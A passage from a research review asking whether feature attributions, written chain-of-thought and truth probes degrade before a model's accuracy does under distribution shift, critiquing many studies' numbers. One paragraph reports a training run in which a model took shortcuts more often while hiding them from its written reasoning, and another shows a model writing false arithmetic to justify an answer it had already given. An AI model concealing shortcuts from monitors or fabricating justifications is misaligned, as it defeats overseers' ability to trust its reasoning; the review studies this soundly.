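Dhayalkar's second experiment has a clearer result. Dhayalkar added a marker word that gave away the label in 80% of the training examples, and left the validation examples unmarked. The share of attribution on the marker peaked around epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed fairly high, at 84% to 90%, so someone who saw only the accuracy might not have suspected a shortcut.

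At epoch 3, though, accuracy was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than in the runs without the marker, which a developer could notice by training a clean model for comparison. Measuring the attribution on the marker also requires knowing which word it is, as with the shortcuts that Singhal and colleagues studied. Dhayalkar did not test the models on shifted data, such as examples with the markers swapped, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attributions would have predicted a later failure.

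### Did attributions give an early warning in a hospital?

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues trained a model on 40,309 emergency department visits at Southampton General Hospital in England to predict which patients the hospital would admit. On later visits, up to the end of April 2020, the model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the first COVID-19 lockdown to 0.826 after it began.

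For each week, Duckworth and colleagues also calculated every feature's average share of the total attribution. They used shares because the hospital was admitting a larger proportion of patients, which would have increased the raw Shapley values. The shares for breathing rate and mode of arrival rose in March 2020, before and during the lockdown that began on 23 March. The weekly AUROC did not drop significantly until after the first few weeks of the pandemic. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that tracking attributions could prompt retraining before performance falls significantly.

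The apparent lead may partly reflect noise in the weekly AUROC. The AUROC for the whole lockdown period, which covered 4,726 visits, had a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.012. Before the lockdown, the hospital had roughly 1,500 visits a week, so the interval for a single week would be about ±0.02. The AUROC eventually fell by only 0.03, so it could have started to fall in early March without the change being statistically significant. As with corrupted images, the less noisy measure will tend to show a change first.

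The breathing-rate signal had also peaked earlier, in December 2019, possibly because of the flu season, but the model's performance was stable at the time. A hospital that treated the signal as a warning of model failure would have had a false alarm then, although the peak might have been a useful warning about flu. Duckworth and colleagues did not choose an alarm threshold or count false alarms.

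Simpler signals changed in March too. Fewer people walked into the department, the average patient was older, and staff recorded vital signs more often. The study doesn't test whether attributions changed before these signals did. The main advantage of attributions in this case is that they show which changes affected the model's predictions. The hospital learns soon after each prediction whether the patient was admitted, so it could have monitored performance directly.

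Whether the model got worse depends on the measure. Its average precision, which summarises how many of its predicted admissions were correct, rose during the pandemic because more patients needed admission, not because the model had become better at identifying them. Anyone measuring behaviour by average precision would have seen the attributions change without a later decline in performance.

One response to these ambiguities is to combine several monitors. *FMMO* (2026) treats attributions, input drift tests and confidence-based estimates as inadequate on their own, and raises an alert if any of them detects a problem. This should catch more failures, but it also produces more false alarms. If three independent monitors each raise a false alarm on 1 batch in 100, the combined system will raise one on about 3 in 100.

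*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) examines whether attribution monitoring raises an alarm before the model fails, and by how much. It notes that earlier studies of attribution monitoring used tabular data and did not ask this question. It studies models that work on graphs, which are data made up of items and the links between them. When a type of link becomes rarer, its total attribution falls even if the model relies on each remaining link as much as before. The study therefore divides the attribution by how often that type of link is present.

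Attributions could change before accuracy falls if the model has a fallback feature. Suppose a fraud detector links accounts by shared addresses and phone numbers. If the addresses gradually disappear from the data, the attributions can shift to the phone numbers while the predictions are still correct, which would give the operator time to act. If both disappear at once, the predictions can fail as soon as the attributions change.

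## Does written reasoning break down before the final answer?

A chain of thought consists of statements that can be true or false, so it can go wrong in ways that an attribution can't. Suppose someone makes a few typos when asking a model for the total cost of 3 pens at £4 each and 2 pads at £5 each. The model might write "3 × 4 = 14" and still give the correct total of £22, or it might write out every step correctly and then answer £23.

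If reasoning generally fails before the final answer does, small changes to a question should mostly produce right answers with broken reasoning, and larger changes should make the answers wrong too. Most of the relevant experiments test a mild covariate shift by making small changes to questions that are meant to leave the correct answer the same.

### Right answers with broken explanations

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for changes that would spoil a model's reasoning without changing its answer. They had five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters state an answer first and then explain it. For each question that a model got right, they inserted random tokens (words or fragments of words) amounting to about a fifth of the question's length. They then replaced some of these tokens over up to five rounds, choosing replacements that would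 raise

L_c − λL_a,

where L_c measures the change in the model's predictions for the explanation, L_a measures the change in its predictions for the answer, and λ adjusts for their different lengths. After each round they checked the answer. If it was still right, GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation was sound.

In one example, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. With fragments of text inserted into the problem, a small DeepSeek model still answered 16, but its explanation counted one fragment, "amps-bal", as a fourth person with 2 balloons and gave a total of 18.

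The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It covers only the questions that the model originally got right.

| Change to the question | Right answer, sound reasoning | Right answer, bad reasoning | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertions | 49.1% | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Insertions chosen by the search | 39.0% | 14.7% | 46.3% |

Among the answers that stayed right, about 17% had bad reasoning after random insertions and about 27% after a search designed to preserve the answer. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is sound. But answers became wrong more often than they stayed right with bad reasoning, by about four to one under random insertions and three to one under the search.

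The search comes close to directly testing whether the answer or the explanation fails first, because it stops at the first round in which either one fails. If both fail in the same round, the question counts as a wrong answer, which biases the result somewhat towards answers failing first. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that altered the model's numerical representation of the question without changing its words. Wrong answers outnumbered right answers with bad reasoning in 29 of the 30 combinations of two versions, five models and three datasets.

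They also varied how many tokens they inserted, which gives a rough curve.

| Inserted tokens, as a share of the question's length | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 69.6% | 45.1% | 42.2% | 45.6% |
| Right answer, bad reasoning | 12.7% | 15.2% | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| Wrong answer | 17.7% | 39.7% | 51.4% | 52.9% |

If explanations failed first, the most common failure at 10% should be right answers with bad reasoning. These are slightly less common than wrong answers, although the difference could easily be chance. The test used 400 questions, and Llama-3-8B gets only about 16% of GSM8K right in this format, so the percentages are probably based on about 65 questions. The curve suggests that answers and explanations start to fail at about the same strength.

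### What the answer-first design can show

Jiang and colleagues made the models answer first so that a faulty explanation could not cause a wrong answer. The models therefore had to solve multi-step problems before writing down any steps, and then justify their answers. The findings apply to explanations written after the fact, and may not hold for reasoning that a model uses to reach its answer.

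The answer can also distort the explanation. In one problem, 48 doughnuts are divided equally among 4 boxes, and the model has to find how many are in each box. Inserting the word "preferred" changed 48 to "4 preferred8". Mistral-7B still answered 12, then wrote that 4 boxes of 4 doughnuts make 16 and that 16 / 4 = 12. The model seems to have written the false division to reach the answer it had already given.

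Another source of doubt is the judge, GPT-3.5, which agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. If every surviving explanation were sound and the judge wrongly rejected a fifth of them, the measured rate of bad reasoning would be 20%, more than the 17% found after random insertions. The judge's errors may not all be wrongful rejections, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it rejects explanations of unchanged questions. They also required only the original answer to be right, so some of the original explanations may already have been faulty.

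Jiang and colleagues seem to have misclassified at least one of their published examples. A dog's owner gives away 7 puppies and has 5 left, and the model must work out how many there were at the start. Llama-3-8B answers 15, although its explanation repeatedly arrives at the correct total of 12. The paper lists this as a right answer with wrong reasoning, but it is a wrong answer with right reasoning.

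Luck may account for some of the highest rates. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DeepSeek model kept the right answer but gave bad reasoning in 33.1% of cases after changes to the numerical representation. It kept the right answer in only 43.1% of cases overall, which is no better than guessing, so some of the 33.1% may be lucky guesses made after both the answer and the reasoning had broken down.

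### Answers that fail while the reasoning still applies

An answer can also change when the argument for it is still valid. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) used 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and reasoning that four small language models had written for them. They had GPT-4o-mini introduce a mistake into each question. Gemini 3 Flash then rated each edit from 0 (does not interfere with the original reasoning) to 3 (clearly favours a different option). On a sample of 80 edited questions, its ratings correlated at 0.89 with a human annotator's.

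One question compares the masses of a litre of feathers and a litre of iron nails. The original reasoning is that feathers are much less dense, so they have less mass. The edit changed the nails to two litres, which makes the difference in mass even larger, but the model changed its answer from the feathers having less mass to having more. Edits rated 0 often changed more than 20% of a model's answers.

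However, the models in the main experiment answered the edited questions without writing any reasoning. The result shows that an answer can be fragile even when a valid argument for it exists, but not that a model wrote out that argument and then contradicted it. Le and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning before answering, and the answers changed about as often. They did not check whether this reasoning was sound, so this doesn't show whether the reasoning or the answer failed first.

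Computer code provides a clearer case. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to the prompts in standard tests, including a programming test called HumanEval. When stray spaces split words in the prompts, models copied the spaces into their code and wrote lines such as "return numbe r". The intended logic was intact, but the programs could not run. Word-level changes, which also included typos and missing words, cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%.

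Converting units can have a similar effect. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. In one test they converted a quantity partway through, for example by writing 240 minutes as 14,400 seconds. The conversion was valid, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 97% to 77%. In one case it answered 9,600 seconds to a question that asked for minutes. Many of the questions don't specify a unit, so some answers marked wrong may be acceptable.

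A strict test of correctness can exaggerate a decline here, whereas accuracy could hide one in the earlier image experiments. A stray space or an unexpected unit causes an answer to be marked wrong, even if the reasoning has hardly changed.

### Reasoning quality and accuracy on the same questions

Romanou and colleagues also measured both reasoning and accuracy in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They altered six multiple-choice tests by adding typos, removing common words such as "the", or putting extra spaces between words. GPT-5 rated the written reasoning from 0 to 100 for coherence, completeness, clarity and support for the answer.

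| Measure | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |
| Accuracy without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Rated quality of reasoning | 89.21 | 87.06 | 2.15 points |

The quality figures come from the paper's regression table, but its text gives the fall as 2.61 points. Both declines are small either way. Writing out the reasoning reduced the loss of accuracy by only 0.41 points.

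The two declines look different when each is divided by the typical variation between responses, estimated in the same regressions. Reasoning quality fell by about 0.20 standard deviations and accuracy by about 0.08, so quality seems to have declined more. But as with the image classifiers, the difference may only reflect that a continuous quality score is more sensitive than right-or-wrong scoring.

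The retained fraction from earlier doesn't settle which declines first either. If guessing would give 25%, accuracy retains 96.5% of its range. Reasoning quality retains 97.6% if the worst reasoning would score 0, but only 94.5% if it would score 50. Romanou and colleagues did not measure what the worst reasoning would score, and they report one overall comparison instead of a curve.

The two measures are also not independent. The judge saw the correct answer but not the model's final answer, and was told to ignore whether the model was right. It would probably still mark down reasoning that plainly led to a wrong option, so some of the fall in quality may come from questions that the model answered incorrectly. A better test would check whether reasoning quality still fell when counting only questions that the model answered correctly in both forms.

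Romanou and colleagues found that higher-quality reasoning was associated with correct answers. They conclude that reasoning protects accuracy mainly when the altered question has not damaged the reasoning. Their accuracy analysis excludes responses from which a script could not extract an answer, so it may miss some of the worst breakdowns.

### How the order depends on coupling

Whether broken reasoning leads to a wrong answer depends on how closely the two are coupled. Let b be the share of responses with broken reasoning, q the chance that such a response has a wrong answer, and r the chance of a wrong answer when the reasoning is sound. The overall error rate is

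error rate = r + b(q − r).

The difference q − r measures the coupling. If it is close to 1, nearly every breakdown in reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so reasoning and accuracy decline together. If it is close to 0, the reasoning can break down completely while accuracy holds. Answers fail first when r rises and b stays low, as with the stray spaces in computer code.

An experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gives a rough estimate of q − r. They gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution and then the same beginning with one equation made false. The table shows how often six of the models reached the right answer.

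| Model | Correct beginning | One false equation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | −1 |

If a shift introduced one such error into 10% of solutions, Gemma's accuracy would fall by about 5.6 points, while Claude's would hardly change. Each percentage comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the gap between the smallest and largest models is clear.

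In one problem, the solution contained the false equation 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini went on to halve 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the solution claimed that 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, used 33 and got the right answer. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, and it also got the right answer, but it never said which equation was false. A monitor that flagged every false equation would be useful for Gemma, but for Claude most of the flagged answers would be correct.

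These estimates may not apply to errors that models make themselves. A model that misreads a question may make a false statement and then fail to correct it because of the same misreading. The planted errors were also fairly obvious, and subtler errors might be harder to recover from.

The coupling between reasoning and answers limits how useful flawed reasoning is as an early warning. When the coupling is loose, reasoning can break down at a milder shift than the answers do, but a flawed chain of thought is then weak evidence that its own answer is wrong. Tight coupling makes a flaw more informative, but accuracy then falls at about the same strength of shift. The flaw could still give a warning within a single response, because it appears before the answer. A rising share of flawed reasoning might also show that the inputs had changed, even if the answers were still right. To test that,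 researchers would have to gradually increase the shift for one model that reasons before it answers. Jiang and colleagues increased the number of insertions step by step, but their model gave its answer first.

### Edits to the reasoning and edits to the question

Le and colleagues measured coupling differently, by editing one step of a model's reasoning and asking for a new answer. On a set of science questions, Llama-3-8B changed its answer only 29% of the time when the edit clearly favoured another option, compared with 84% when an equally strong edit was made to the question instead. In one case, a model had reasoned that a red giant is cooler than other stars because it has used up its hydrogen. In the edited reasoning, the star had gained hydrogen and become hotter, but the model still chose the option that red giants burn at a cooler temperature.

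The coupling between reasoning and answers varied greatly by task as well as by model. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on sports questions, strong edits to the reasoning changed answers 96 percentage points more often than negligible edits did. On StrategyQA, the difference was 37.5 points. Strong edits were rare, so these figures come from few cases.

If the answer stays the same after the written reasoning is edited, this shows loose coupling between the two only if the edit should have changed the answer. Le and colleagues found that more than half of the edited reasoning in an earlier dataset had weak edits. For example, in a question about leaving bacon too long on a hot stove, one edit changed bacon from a meat to a vegetable. This is false, but it doesn't affect what happens when bacon overcooks, so an unchanged answer is not evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

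Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, offer a simplified model that may help explain why edits to the question matter more. They treat reasoning as a series of steps, each depending on the previous step and the question. An error in one step carries over to the next at no more than γ times its size, where γ is less than 1. A change to the question adds an error of up to C times its own size at every step.

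In this model, an error planted k steps before the end shrinks to at most γᵏ of its original size. A change to the question keeps adding new error, so its effect can grow to C/(1 − γ) times the size of the change. With γ = 0.5 and C = 1, at most about 3% of an error planted five steps before the end would remain, while the effect of a change to the question could reach twice the size of the change. This pattern fits the results for Llama-3-8B on science questions, but not those for arithmetic in small models, where one false sum can carry through to the answer without shrinking.

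Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a changed question but can't eliminate it, and they report that their experiments support this. The claim that longer reasoning reduces the effect doesn't seem to follow from their formula. Their upper limit on the effect falls with more steps only if the first step magnifies the change by more than C/(1 − γ), but under their own assumption it can magnify the change by at most C, so the limit rises as the reasoning gets longer. Longer reasoning may still help in practice, but the formula does not explain why.

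### Training can tighten or loosen the link

Two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how much their answers depend on their reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find the best move in chess positions. The models first learned from worked examples to compare several moves and state the chance of winning after each. Some then received rewards only for choosing good moves. Others also received rewards for correct statements in their reasoning, which a program checked against a chess engine, and for choosing the move they had given the highest chance of winning.

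Kim and colleagues then altered the stated chances of winning so that the moves ranked differently. This changed the chosen move in 93.6% of positions for the model rewarded for reasoning, but in only 41.5% for the model rewarded for moves alone. When they replaced the move named in the reasoning's conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%. Part of the difference arises because the model rewarded for moves alone often stated nearly identical chances for every move, or stated none, which left little to alter.

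Rewarding only the result made the reasoning worse while the results improved, as the table shows for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chess and a much smaller Qwen model on GSM8K. In the table, consistency is how often the move or answer agrees with the model's reasoning.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Worked examples only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| Chess | Then rewards for moves | 54.1% | 31.2% |
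| Chess | Then rewards for moves and reasoning | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K | Worked examples only | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| GSM8K | Then rewards for answers | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| GSM8K | Then rewards for answers and reasoning | 76.3% | 88.9% |

This is a clear case of written reasoning breaking down without a loss of accuracy, but it was caused by training, not unfamiliar inputs. It also affects any later test of whether reasoning breaks down before the final answer. The chess model with 31.2% consistency is already so inconsistent that its reasoning might appear stable under a shift only because it can't get much worse.

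Tighter coupling did not make accuracy more robust. When Kim and colleagues replaced the usual chess prompt with one that allowed free-form reasoning, accuracy fell by 4.8 points for the model with rewards for reasoning and by 4.1 points for the model without them. This contradicts their statement that accuracy fell less with rewards for reasoning.

Training can also make reasoning look better while it becomes less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted admitted shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise its models'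 written reasoning.

A developer who relies on a model's written reasoning as a warning would need to measure again, after each round of training, how much the final answer depends on that reasoning. One way is to plant errors in the reasoning and record how often the answer changes. This test would not reveal shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. To find those, the developer would need tasks with a known shortcut and a way to detect its use from the model's actions.

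## Do probes lose accuracy before the model does?

A probe reads a property directly from a model's activations, so it might reveal a mistake that the model's written reasoning hides. Many studies use truth probes, which score how likely a statement is to be true. A linear truth probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b to fit statements they have labelled true or false.

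Probes can usefully be compared with P(True), a measure of the model's own judgement. To compute it, researchers show the model a statement, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two possible replies. P(True) comes from the model's output, so it counts as behaviour, although it can differ from accuracy on ordinary questions.

A probe that lost accuracy before the model did would not automatically warn an operator, because it would keep producing scores and the operator could not tell without labels that they had become less accurate. The order matters mainly because it affects whether a probe can still monitor a model after the inputs change.

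### Fixed and retrained probes

Researchers train a fixed probe on one dataset and run it unchanged on a shifted one to test whether it transfers. To test whether the information is still readable in the activations, they use a retrained probe: they fit a new probe to labelled examples from the shifted dataset and test it on other examples from that dataset.

Suppose a model has only two activations. In familiar data, true statements cluster around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0), so the probe learns to classify a statement as true when the first activation is above 0. The table shows what might happen after a shift.

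| What happens to the clusters | True | False | Fixed probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They turn | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | Fails | Works |
| They merge | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Fails | Fails |
| They move together | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | Ranks correctly but calls everything true | Works |

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a pattern like the one in the first row for probes that predict whether a model's answer is right. Probes trained on other tasks did badly, especially when the answers were long, but probes trained and tested on the same task still did well.

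Neither experiment measures the model's behaviour. If the clusters turn, the fixed probe can fail while the model still answers correctly, because its later layers may still use the information properly. A retrained probe can also work while the model fails, because information can remain readable without influencing the answer.

### Truth probes on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested retrained probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For the other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), they paired questions with right or wrong answers.

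They altered the statements in five ways:

- adding one to five typos
- inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters
- changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*
- negating the statement, which reverses whether it is true
- translating it into French or Spanish

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is

exp(−average log probability of each token).

Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. For a model with public training data, average perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often word sequences from the statements appeared in that data, so perplexity is a reasonable but imperfect measure of that frequency.

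For each altered dataset, Haller and colleagues trained new probes and measured their AUROC, then fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. On the original True-False statements, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The paper's appendix swaps the two probe figures, but P(True) has the steepest slope in both versions.

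In this model, the output measure declined faster than the information in the activations, but the evidence is fairly weak. The slopes have standard errors of 0.07 to 0.09, so the gap between them is only about 1.5 to 1.8 standard errors if the errors are independent.

The units of the slopes are also unclear. Haller and colleagues call them standardised without defining the term. An ordinary standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation, so it can't be below −1, but one of theirs is −5.30. The slopes may be in percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity. Within one model and dataset, all three methods share a perplexity scale, so comparing their slopes probably still makes sense.

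The order differs for other models. These are the True-False slopes for five of them:

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

P(True) had the steepest decline in six of the ten models on True-False. Across all 40 model-dataset combinations, it had a lower slope than the non-linear probe in only 17.

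Some of the flat slopes probably don't indicate robustness, because a measure that starts near chance can't fall much further. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its starting AUROC was only 0.59. The linear probe for Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00, with a standard error of 0.00, on all four datasets. It seems more likely that this probe never worked than that no alteration affected it.

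The steep slopes for Llama 70B may also be due to the choice of layers. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last, which skipped more than 40 consecutive layers in the middle of the 80-layer model. A probe on one of those layers might have lost less accuracy. They also chose each layer using the original statements, so a retrained probe would miss information that had become easier to read at a different layer.

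### Negation, translation and topic

Negation is the clearest case of an output measure getting worse when probe performance does not. On True-False, negating the statements changed neither their perplexity nor the AUROC of Llama 8B's retrained probes, but P(True) performed noticeably worse. The activations therefore still separated true statements from false ones, even though the model's own judgements had become less reliable.

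Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more than the other alterations did at similar perplexity levels. A statement can therefore seem familiar, as measured by perplexity, and still be hard for both the probes and the model to judge.

The decline also varied by topic. On MMLU questions, the non-linear probe's slope for Llama 8B was −0.57 for sociology and −2.04 for high school world history, although the starting AUROCs were similar, at 0.80 and 0.83. The five topics with the longest questions have the five steepest slopes, and their text starts with low perplexity. If the alterations raise perplexity by fewer units in such text, the same loss of AUROC would give a steeper slope, so the steeper slope for history does not necessarily mean that the model's knowledge of history is more fragile.

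### Questions the model had answered correctly

Haller and colleagues also looked at only the MMLU questions that Llama 8B had answered correctly. The non-linear probe's slope was −0.67 on these questions, compared with −0.53 on the full set. For P(True), the slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.59 on the full set. The information therefore became harder to read at least as quickly on questions that the model could answer as on the full set.

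The researchers checked the model's answers on the unaltered questions, so this result doesn't establish that the activations degrade while the answers stay right. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, but only 400 of those 700 with heavy punctuation noise. The probes and the model would then be losing accuracy together, but the study would still count all 700 questions as correctly answered.

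To tell whether probes lose accuracy before the model does, researchers would also need to have the model answer each altered question, then check whether probe accuracy fell even on the questions it still answered correctly.

They would also have to allow for different starting points. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with models' own answers without any shift. For the model GPT-J, the results were:

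| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

On CREAK, the model's answers were already at chance, so only the probe's accuracy could fall toward chance. The probe was also better calibrated than the model, and in most of their disagreements at least one of them was uncertain. They also did well on partly different questions, and averaging their predictions raised accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%. Disagreement between a probe and the model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the model had the right answer internally and failed to give it.

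### When the new data contain less information

A retrained probe can also score lower because the new inputs contain less information about the property it predicts. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) separates this effect from damage to the model's internal representation, and also measures the model's behaviour.

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies. The model sees each study's result, xᵢ, and the variance of its sampling error, σᵢ². It has to infer τ², which is how much the true effects vary between studies. If τ² were known, the right weight for each study would be

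1/(σᵢ² + τ²).

The probe estimates the logarithm of the total weight from the activations. Garg then shifted the data so that sampling error became the main source of variation between results.

In the largest model, the probe's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest R² that any method could achieve from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The R² available from the sampling variances alone rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Taking these as the ceiling and the floor, the share of the available information that the probe recovered was

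before the shift: (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78

after the shift: (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82.

This is like the retained fraction used earlier, except that the floor and ceiling are recalculated for the new data. The representation appears to have got worse on the raw score but not on the adjusted score.

In all but the smallest models, prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold. Much of this was unavoidable because the new task was harder. On familiar data, the models' error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knew τ². After the shift, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's. The models' predictions therefore got worse even allowing for the harder data, while the share of information that the probe could read from the activations held steady. However, the models had fewer than a million parameters, and nobody knows the exact ceiling in a large language model.

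### Do truth probes transfer to new tasks?

Fixed probes have often failed on new tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They tested it on eight other datasets and compared it with the model's own judgement of whether each answer was correct.

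| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Model's own judgement | 63.0% | 63.3% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the probe clearly failed, keeping only about 14% of its advantage over guessing, while the model's own judgement lost no accuracy. The datasets differ in difficulty, though, so this compares different tasks, not a gradual shift within one task.

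Liu, Chen and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task. On the same eight datasets, which came from other types of task, the probes were 69% to 70% accurate, compared with 65% for the model's own judgement. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. The researchers interpreted these results as support for a universal boundary between true and false in the activations. But adding training examples from the eight datasets raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy from 69% to 79%, so a lot of the information that probe could use was still specific to each dataset.

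Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, were more pessimistic. They trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's answers were right. Probes transferred fairly well between three sets of factual questions, but poorly to or from biology and maths. Probes trained on six of the datasets together still lost substantial accuracy on the seventh. The best weighted combination of six probes, each trained on one of the other datasets, also did worse than a probe trained on the target task.

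The title somewhat overstates how close the probes are to orthogonal. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of more than 60 degrees, while orthogonal directions are at 90. The main model has 3,584 activations at the probed layer, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so probes with a cosine of 0.3, for example, have something in common. More similar probes also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, but similarity accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

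Some newer detectors transfer better. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector for Qwen 2.5 7B, the main model in the study by Azizian and colleagues, on each of four datasets in turn. Its AUROC on the others was mostly between 0.72 and 0.93. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested whether a fixed probe could detect errors in linking entities to facts given in the prompt. Across six models, the probe's advantage over the model's own confidence averaged 0.10 under three shifts: new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interference. The task stayed the same, which is probably easier for a fixed probe than moving from trivia to arithmetic. Another approach is to read only activations that causally affect the answer, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does for computer code.

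### A change of style and a change of exam

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to change one aspect of the data at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each one in four styles, with a right and a wrong answer. For each of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a probe on the textbook style, then tested it on other styles and on two other sets of exam questions, MMLU-medical and MedMCQA.

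The table gives the average AUROC for the four models and the share of the probe's usable range (AUROC above 0.5) that remained.

| Test data | AUROC | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook style | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Patient's language | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Internet slang | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Clinical notes | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| MedMCQA | 0.56 | 0.22 |

In a separate test, a change of medical specialty lowered AUROC by only 0.03. The average loss from a change of style was 0.095, compared with losses of 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe is largely robust to changes of style but not to some changes of exam.

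The loss was much larger than average on clinical notes, where the probe kept less than half of its usable range. The style results also somewhat understate the loss, because the researchers picked the layer with the best test result for each style. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, as a hospital might have to, the average loss rose from 0.095 to 0.160.

Answer length may exaggerate the loss from changing exams. When Claude rewrote the questions, it tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on them. On MedQA's original answers, word count was almost useless, and a probe trained and tested on them scored only 0.65. That probe, kept fixed, did equally well on MMLU-medical and only about 0.09 worse on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues argue that answer length doesn't affect their comparisons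 because they built all the inputs the same way, but the MedMCQA items in the main test kept their original wording.

Their other tests also suggest that the wording of the answers matters. When Claude rewrote only the MedMCQA questions in MedQA's style, the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.56. When Claude rewrote the answers too, the fixed probe reached 0.73 and a retrained one 0.77, so the fixed probe could use most of the information still readable on the rewritten items. The improvement may partly reflect the longer correct answers.

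P(True), the strongest of the output measures, lost 0.063 on average when the style changed, so the fixed probe declined more than the model's own judgement. This is the opposite of the True-False result for Llama 8B, where Haller and colleagues retrained the probe each time. Mishra and colleagues do not report how often the models answered the exam questions correctly, so we can't tell whether the probe declined before task accuracy.

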